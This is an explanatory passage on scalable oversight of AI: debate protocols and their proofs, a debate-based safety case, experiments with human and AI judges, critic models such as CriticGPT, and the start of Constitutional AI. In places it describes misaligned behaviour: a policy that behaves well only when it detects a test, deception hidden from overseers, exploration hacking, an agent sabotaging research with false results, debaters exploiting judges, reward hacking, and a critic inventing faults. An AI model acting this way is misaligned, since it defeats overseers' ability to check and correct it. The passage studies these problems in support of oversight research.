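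All the possible arguments and replies form a tree far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through it, so this one never covers the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. If both debaters choose their moves well, the winner would probably also have won if the judge had read the whole tree.

Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They regard this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings, and researchers have since tested it with people and with language models.

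Debate is mainly a training method. After training, the model can answer without an opponent. People couldn't judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates.

### What NP and PSPACE mean here

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a comparison from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. Suppose the judge can do only calculations whose time grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the question. Alone, the judge can solve problems in the class P. If an AI supplies a solution to check, the judge can also settle problems in NP. For example, finding a route that takes the delivery robot past 40 offices in under ten minutes may require a very long search, but anyone can time a proposed route.

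For some questions, even a proposed answer is hard to check. One example is whether a building manager can place three chargers so that the robot can always reach one, whichever five of the building's 100 corridors are closed. Checking every case for a single placement would mean going through about 75 million combinations of closures. In a debate, Alice proposes three places, Bob names the five closures that would cause the most trouble, and the judge checks only that case.

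Each extra turn lets debate handle questions with one more "whatever the other side does" in them. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

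The result assumes optimal play. Alice has to find a good set of places whenever one exists, and Bob has to find the closures that defeat a bad one. If Bob misses them, the judge approves a bad layout after checking a case in which it works. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Irving and colleagues say the comparison is only an analogy and they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

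Proponents of debate take some confidence from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. But KataGo, another Go program that learned from self-play, never learned to defend against the ring trap. Debaters trained against copies of themselves might have similar gaps, so neither would raise an objection that a differently trained opponent would find.

### Finding one bad command among 1,024

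Suppose Alice presents a plan of 1,024 commands for moving files and claims that it never deletes the only backup. Her claim is false because command 412 moves the backup to a temporary folder and command 700 empties that folder, though neither command looks dangerous on its own.

Irving and colleagues describe a way to settle disputes about long processes by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Alice first says which files exist, and where, after command 512 and after command 1,024. Bob then says which half of the plan contains a false claim. If Alice has admitted that the backup was in the temporary folder after command 512, the false claim is in the second half. Alice now describes the files after command 768, and Bob picks a half again. The disputed range halves each round, so after the tenth round only command 700 is left.

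The judge sees the files before command 700, the command itself, and Alice's claim that the backup still exists afterwards. The judge can check this in about a minute. If Alice had instead lied about the files after command 512 and said that the backup was still in its old folder, Bob would have picked the first half. The debate would then have ended at command 412, where the judge would have seen the backup move. A plan of a million commands would need only 20 rounds.

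Alice wins if the judge looks at the last command and finds that it does what she said, but the judge has then checked only one command. Her win is good evidence that the other 1,023 are safe only if Bob searched them well. If Bob had chosen halves by tossing a coin, a debate would reach a single bad command once in 1,024 tries on average. It would then take about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching it, which is slower than reading the whole plan.

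The method also works only if the process involves no chance. If a command's effect depends on which of two servers happens to answer first, Alice can't predict where the files will be after command 512.

### Debating a whole policy

A debate about a plan checks a single answer and leaves the policy that produced it unchecked. For a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, Irving and colleagues suggest one debate per action, but each verdict then covers only that action.

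Two AIs could also debate a claim about every situation. Alice might claim that the delivery robot's policy never takes it into a stairwell. Bob names a starting position and a set of sensor readings, and the judge runs the robot from there. Bob's role is nearly the same as that of Christiano's auxiliary AI, except that Alice can reply, for example by showing that Bob's readings could never occur in a real building. A chance to reply is more useful when the harm is hard to recognise, as with reckless advice.

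Bob still has to find a situation in which the policy fails. This could be impossible if the policy behaves well whenever it detects a test. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of debate with transparency tools, which are methods for examining what happens inside a network. The debaters can inspect each other's internals, and one can win by showing the judge dangerous reasoning in the other. Suppose Bob finds a part of Alice's network that becomes active only during tests. Bob could show the judge that Alice behaves differently when that part is switched off. The judge could repeat the experiment and learn that the policy is unsafe before a real emergency occurs.

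This kind of evidence is harder to check than a robot's behaviour on the stairs. The judge can confirm that switching off part of a network changes its behaviour, but the claim that this part represents a dangerous plan is an interpretation that depends on the tools. Hubinger thinks a simpler proposal, in which people inspect a model with transparency tools after training, probably wouldn't catch a model that was actively trying to trick them. Checks during training might prevent deception from developing, which is a reason to make inspection part of the debate game. But Hubinger warns that a model may be able to hide deception even from a stronger overseer, if deception is easier to hide than to detect.

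### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can win even when its opponent knows it is lying. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers.

You can know that a number is not prime without knowing its factors. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. The factors of 91 are easy to find. For a 600-digit product of two large primes, a computer can run a similar test very quickly, but no known method could find the factors in any reasonable time. The RSA encryption system relies on this difficulty.

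Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can only guess which. Alice then divides the range Bob disputes into ten more, and the process repeats. After about 600 rounds, the judge checks a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor, so Alice wins.

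Here Bob could have won by showing the judge the remainder test, if the rules had allowed it. In other disputes, Bob may have no such decisive evidence. Someone might defend a robot's policy by dividing all possible situations into thousands of types and claiming that the policy is safe in each. Bob might have good reason to think that a policy trained the way this one was fails somewhere, but be unable to say where. The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to search, because many correct arguments look the same.

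This problem doesn't affect the PSPACE result, because debaters with unlimited computing power could find the factors. But for real debaters, it is a serious objection to the central claim. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to require Alice to write out the argument in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a calculation that follows agreed instructions for T steps, some of which require a human judgement. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob disputes one of them, and the judge checks only that step.

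When a debate is about a calculation that takes T steps, an honest debater can provably always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly more than the calculation itself takes, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The proof assumes cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater that haven't seen the debate. A liar then has to keep its story consistent across copies that can't communicate.

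For the backup plan, Alice would list the files after each of the 1,024 commands. Bob would work through the list, find the error at command 700 without guessing, and report it. Alice couldn't use the argument about prime numbers, because nobody can write out 10⁶⁰⁰ divisions.

The theorem therefore applies only if the debaters can write out a complete argument that people could check given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their later study, they explain that an AI that writes software would have to document every piece of code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. The debaters also have to predict very accurately what a human judge would say about each step.

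People often disagree, so a second theorem treats human judgement as probabilistic. For example, Alice might leave one study out of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, claiming that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters. With this method, the honest side wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating a debate makes the result more reliable.

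The second theorem assumes that a small, consistent bias in the judgements has only a limited effect on the final result. If a change in the judges shifts the probability of each judgement by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points, where K is a fixed number. The number of judgements required grows with K².

The number of judgements can be very large even though it doesn't grow. If K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues probably chose the numbers to keep the proof simple, so a practical version might need far fewer judgements, but the theorem alone doesn't show that debate is feasible.

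### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Writing everything out gives up one of the main attractions of debate, which is that the debaters need to examine only a small part of a huge argument. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to keep this advantage without allowing obfuscated arguments. It changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into a few subclaims.
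2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly says whether his probability is too high or too low. Bob also loses points if his probabilities in one round are inconsistent with those in the previous round.

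In the argument about prime numbers, Bob could give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so whichever range she picks probably contains none, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. After another such round, the error is about 0.01. A flaw that neither debater can find therefore earns Alice almost nothing, whereas under the earlier rules it would have won the debate.

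By the theorem, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable, Alice's average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who limits Alice's payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions Alice answers correctly. Training Alice to earn more should therefore lead to more correct answers.

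This guarantee holds on average over many questions but may fail on a particular one. The bound on Bob's computing also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers, so training would have to find Bob some other way.

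The most important assumption is stability, which means that if each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be mistaken to overturn this, which makes ρ slightly less than 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, a single mistake would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

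The claim about the backup is maximally sensitive, because one bad command makes it false. Each time Alice divides the plan in half, ρ is 2. Over ten rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of only 1/2,048, and training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than checking every command. Any claim that something never happens has the same structure, including most of the safety properties discussed so far.

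If Alice has only sensitive arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. They hope that the questions people care about fall into two groups. Claims that depend on every detail being right, as in mathematics, could go to a proof checker such as Lean, and claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence could go to debate. The question about the backup would belong in the first group. Proving that the plan runs without permission to delete the backup would be enough, whatever the plan's 1,024 commands are.

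An early preprint of the proof defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version replaces the definition.

### A safety case based on debate

Even a correct theorem about debate wouldn't show that a particular AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what else a developer would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

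In their example, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research, and the agent might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent runs for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and does work that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The company trained the agent through debate and keeps training it this way during use. It accepts a paper only if the paper is undefeated in several debates.

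The argument consists of four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small during use, because training continues.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. Debate training could at best put an upper bound on how often the agent is wrong, which is much weaker than showing that it never takes a particular action. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to low-stakes uses, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. They also cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, because the agent might save its errors for the moments when they matter most. The argument wouldn't cover an agent that could delete a company's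 only backup with one command.

Buhl and colleagues identify several gaps. The first is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Bob might know an argument that would expose Alice but never use it, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other ideas, continuing to train Bob against an unchanging Alice to see whether Alice's reward falls. Researchers attacked KataGo in the same way, but some of their searches failed against programs that a later opponent beat. An unchanged reward would therefore be fairly weak evidence that Bob had nothing left to find.

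Another gap is the quality of human judgement. Random mistakes should average out during training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones, such as a bias that many judges share. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to support. A judge who sees only the last subclaim may also miss an inconsistency between parts of the debate. For example, Alice could use a word in two senses, so that every subclaim is true but the conclusion is false.

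The safety argument also needs a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate for this, but it wasn't yet public, and they had no evidence that real research questions meet its stability condition. They concluded that nobody could yet make a strong case for safety on this basis.

### Theoretical results from 2026

Researchers have since made progress on the theory, though not on exploration hacking or biased judges. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the disputed calculation runs on a circuit with a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the gate's 20-bit number, its output and its two inputs, a total of 23 bits. This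 would save human time, but the result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on prover-estimator debate for the same kinds of problem. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first calculates how sensitive the argument is, and Alice loses if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

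In the drug example, Bob picks one of the 66 studies that Alice says support the drug. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 17 of those claims are false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. His chance of picking a false claim in all three of three such rounds is about one in 64, and 190 debates would have a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion. With 99 subclaims at every level, checking the whole argument would mean judging nearly a million claims.

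This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so he works more like an auditor checking a random sample of invoices than an opponent looking for a flaw.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second AI. They argue that it may be unrealistic to expect two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, as debate requires. They prove that a single untrusted AI can convince a judge of the result of a calculation, provided that the result wouldn't change if a small fraction of the human judgements in it were wrong. The judge makes spot checks, and needs to make more of them when this fraction is smaller. They suggest that many tasks could meet the condition through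 redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

Keeping extra copies of the backup doesn't help much. The plan could keep three and claim only that at least one survives, but a claim that any particular copy survives still depends on every command.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs if the only way to learn what a human judge would say is to ask. For the backup plan, their bound means that Bob and the judge together must check at least 922 of the 1,024 commands to be right 95% of the time. Bob can do nearly all of the checking, as in doubly-efficient debate, so the judge may still need to check only one command. This much checking is practical for a plan of this length, but not for an argument with more branches than any computer could check.

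The bound might not hold if the debaters knew more about how humans reach their judgements. In classical complexity theory, the strongest proof systems work because the verifier can use the code of the computation it is checking. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, but they leave open whether some weaker knowledge of it would help.

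## Experiments on debate and AI critics

Researchers have tested whether lying is harder than refuting a lie by staging debates about questions whose answers they already knew and counting how often the judge got them right. Other experiments use a *critic*, a model that points out faults in an answer or piece of work without having to defend an answer of its own.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

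Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal included a small experiment that involved no people and no language. Two programs received a picture of a handwritten digit, which was hidden from the judge, a small neural network. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, only by taking turns to reveal single pixels of the pen stroke. After four or six pixels, the judge chose between the two digits.

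The judge had learned to recognise digits from random pixels. With six random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, and debate raised this to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The test was strict, because the honest program got credit for a picture only if it could win against each of the nine wrong digits.

The liar had to name its digit at the start. Without this rule, it could change its claim during the game, and accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. In most successful lies, the liar claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. Most of a 5 fits inside an 8, and the rules didn't let the honest program reveal the blank area where an 8 would have had ink.

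These figures are weak evidence about how debate would work with human judges. The judge in the experiment had no prior opinions, and nobody could flatter or confuse it. Before each move, the programs tried 10,000 continuations on the judge itself, which nobody can do with a person. They also couldn't fake a pixel, whereas a debate in words consists mostly of claims, which can be false. Some of the gain may come from well-chosen pixels rather than from debate, since the comparison was with random pixels. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

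### Stories the judge hasn't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human judges and debaters. Their 19 participants included 12 members of a university debating team. Each debate was over two answers, one right and one wrong, to a hard question about a science fiction story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and incurred a small penalty for each extra round.

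Michael and colleagues compared debates with sessions in which a single adviser talked to the judge and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 sessions with an adviser, a statistically significant difference. Debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the sessions with advisers began months after the debates and the mix of participants had changed.

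Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 advisers were bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when the adviser defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time.

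Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had missed evidence that would have helped. In 52% of the failed sessions with an adviser, the adviser was lying and the judge failed to draw out the key evidence. More skilled debaters should miss less evidence, but more skilled advisers should be better at hiding it. Debate might therefore improve as AI systems become more persuasive, while advice gets worse.

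Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this with the same kind of story and better AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They selected their 21 human judges from 30 people for agreeing with other judges and explaining their verdicts well. The table shows results from both experiments, with Michael and colleagues' in the 2023 rows. Guessing would score 50%.

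| Year | Debaters or adviser | Judges | Judge alone | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and having a model that hadn't read the story pick the most convincing one. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. Debaters improved more at defending the right answer than the wrong one. Advisers improved more at defending the wrong answer, perhaps because their training had already made them good at defending correct ones.

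This is encouraging for debate as a training method, since training rewards debaters for being persuasive. However, choosing the best of 16 arguments selects for persuasiveness much less strongly than training does. Like the opponent that found KataGo's ring trap, a dishonest debater might need long training before it finds a trick that works on judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed such tricks.

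Both experiments also depended on quotations that nobody could fake. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a liar could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. The quotations serve the same purpose as the pixels, and much of what debate achieved was to show the judge the right passages.

### Judges who see the same question

A superhuman AI might know more than the judge, or it might reason better from the same information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in both cases, using nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models, some of them much weaker, acted as judges.

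Debate beat a single adviser throughout, but an adviser who defends the wrong answer half of the time is a weak rival. A more demanding test is whether the judge does better with a debate than by answering alone. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
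- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, also did worse.

Even for questions about an article, judges did best when they could read the article themselves. A building manager who has time to read the delivery robot's two-line policy shouldn't replace reading it with a debate.

Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. The adviser was usually right, but when it was wrong, judges tended to believe it. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing these errors, though it also persuaded them to reject some correct answers. For safety this is often worthwhile, since approving a harmful plan is usually worse than rejecting a safe one.

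More persuasive debaters raised the judges' accuracy here too, but by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Extra rounds of debate had no significant effect. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been poor at following debates because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly.

### People who start with the wrong answer

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the plot before the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people often already have opinions. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed would probably say that American policy on them in the 1970s supported early research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

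Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements on ten scientific and technological subjects and arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. No text was hidden and no software checked quotations. Each person judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% to 48.8%). On average, the debates changed people's minds in the right direction, which partly addresses Irving and colleagues' worry. But 57.6% is not far above guessing and is far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, so relying on one such judge for an important decision would be risky.

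Irving and colleagues had proposed combining several judges as one remedy. When Carro and colleagues did this with a weighted vote, human accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to each other can backfire, though. In groups of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The opposite happened in more varied groups.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one question helped people with a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak support for their conclusion that the benefit carries over.

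Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate could correct fewer mistakes and mislead them on more questions. In most settings, Carro and colleagues found no gain for AI judges comparable to the one for people. This is a problem for the plan to have a model predict human verdicts and judge most training debates, unless developers can show that the model responds to arguments as people do.

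The debaters in all of these experiments were people or existing models that followed instructions. Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026 that test debate more directly as a training method, by looking at what models learn from it. Wells and others trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. This improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and others found that debate training reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intends) compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

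### Faults that a model detects but doesn't explain

A critic is a simpler setup than a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game, which anyone with the story can check in seconds.

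To test whether critiques help, Saunders and colleagues paid people to write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Other people then looked for faults. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with eight critiques from a model. The critiques didn't seem to lower their standards, since the summary writers considered 71% of the assisted group's objections valid, compared with 73% for people working alone.

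Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws, so finding none is weak evidence that a summary is sound. By the kind of calculation Kaur uses, if a search finds 45% of flaws and never wrongly reports one, finding nothing divides the odds of a flaw by only about 1.8.

A model may also be able to detect a fault without pointing it out. Saunders and colleagues measured this in the following way:

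1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. It estimates the probability that each answer contains a flaw, and the answer with the lower probability wins.
3. Separately, it writes a critique of each answer. A person rates how serious the objections are, and the answer with the less serious valid objection wins.
4. The researchers compare the quality of the answers that win in step 2 with those that win in step 3.

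If step 2 picks better answers, the model's estimates contain information that its critiques leave out. This happened with summaries and 3-SAT logic puzzles. The critiques did better on addition and questions about school reading passages. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between estimates and critiques didn't shrink for summaries.

A model might recognise a careless author's writing style and lower its estimate without having found a particular mistake, so the gap doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything. Even so, the gap limits what an auxiliary AI can contribute. An estimate that a plan has an 80% chance of being unsafe may be a good reason to delay the plan, but it doesn't identify a flaw that people can verify.

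### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

OpenAI tried critics on more realistic work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. One task was to write a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT objected that someone could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. For example, "/safedir_private/passwords.txt" passes the check but is in a different folder.

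For most of the training data, programmers added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that McAleese and colleagues knew what a good critique should mention. The programmers could test bugs on a critic and were supposed to choose ones it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the code, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques like those ranked highly.

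CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers paid to review the same code. The programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. For bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Special training made these false reports less common than ChatGPT's but didn't eliminate them. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many faults the critic reported, and found that longer lists included more real bugs but also more invented or trivial ones. They didn't know which balance would be best for training.

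People who worked with CriticGPT started from its list of comments, deleted many and seldom added their own. Their reviews were much more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They also contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's. People helped mainly by filtering the critic's comments, and didn't make up for what it had missed. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had reported a larger benefit from teamwork in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), where people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model or the people alone.

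McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and gave it a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second reviewers gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, but they suggest that it was picking out worse ones. Still, about three quarters of its warnings didn't lead to a much lower rating.

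The code in these tests was short. McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs that arise from several distant parts of a program. Such bugs are common in large projects and harder to explain.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

By 2026, critics could work on much harder problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples. A strong model proposed a solution, and a copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct.

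The table shows how much the critic helped the judge, compared with when the judge heard only from the proposer. The gain is in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If half the solutions were wrong, a judge who called them all correct would score 33.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by proposer | Solved by judge | Gain |
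|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | none |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | none |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

The three gains came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Their approval rate for these fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Judges had probably been too ready to believe a proposer who argued well, and a critic could show them an input on which the program failed or an example that didn't fit the proposed rule.

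These results are more positive than Kenton and colleagues' results on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, but the two experiments are hard to compare. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic could give its own assessment of what was true, and the baseline was a judge who heard from the proposer rather than one who solved the problem alone. Elasky and colleagues don't claim to have explained the difference in results.

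A stronger critic wasn't enough by itself, since the proposer was also better than the judge at solving the problems in the two pairs with no gain. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which is a separate ability, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Neither condition held in those two pairs. Judges checked the solution much less often after seeing a critique, and treated the critic's disagreement as one more opinion, so a critic can make a weak judge less careful. With only five pairs tested, this explanation is still a hypothesis, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

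Letting the proposer and critic reply to each other made no measurable difference. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' finding about extra rounds, and suggests that a single critique may be able to replace debate on such tasks with less work. Replies might still be useful in training, where the prospect of an answer might make a critic less likely to invent faults.

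Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles because a program can check which solutions are correct. They leave open whether a critic would help as much with an experimental design or a piece of writing, where a judge can't settle a dispute by running a test.

### From one answer to a whole policy

Almost all of these experiments tested whether somebody could judge a single answer, and the researchers usually knew the truth already. In most of the debates, exactly one of the two answers was wrong, but unsafe behaviour may be much rarer than one answer in two. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers, and a judge who has heard a debate about each answer is right 88% of the time, for safe and dangerous answers alike. The judge would probably catch the dangerous answer, but would also flag about 1,200 harmless ones. People would then have to check every flagged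 answer to find the dangerous one.

The researchers chose the questions, so the debaters and critics also didn't have to search for the situation in which something goes wrong. That search may be the hardest part of checking the delivery robot.

CriticGPT's objection to the file-access function comes closest to a check of a whole policy. The function is a rule that covers every possible file path, "never open a file outside this folder" is a safety property, and a file in a folder with a similar name is a counterexample. CriticGPT could find the counterexample by reading a few lines of code, but a critic of a learned policy would have to run the policy in many situations or examine its internals. Skill at reviewing code is weak evidence of how well an AI can do either.

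## Constitutional AI: a model criticises answers against written principles

CriticGPT's training relied on programmers who inserted bugs into code and ranked critiques by hand. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tried to use much less human judgement. They trained a language model to avoid harmful answers without human labels showing which answers were harmful. Instead, people wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a model applied them.

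The method replaces part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat assistants. In that approach, people compare pairs of answers, a *preference model* learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. This usually takes tens of thousands of comparisons. People can read a short list of principles, but Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can work out the combined effect of so many comparisons.

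### One question, from first answer to trained model

The first phase starts with a model that has learned only to be helpful and will therefore help with many harmful requests. In one published example, a user asks for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

1. The model answers. It recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items such as sweets and batteries.
2. The model criticises its answer, following an instruction based on one of the principles. The critique is that the answer gives practical advice on committing a crime.
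3. The model revises the answer. The new version advises against stealing and suggests food banks and assistance programmes.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 three more times, each time with a principle drawn at random.
5. The researchers pair the original question with the revised answers, leave out the critiques, and train a fresh language model on these pairs. They add ordinary helpful answers so that the model stays useful.

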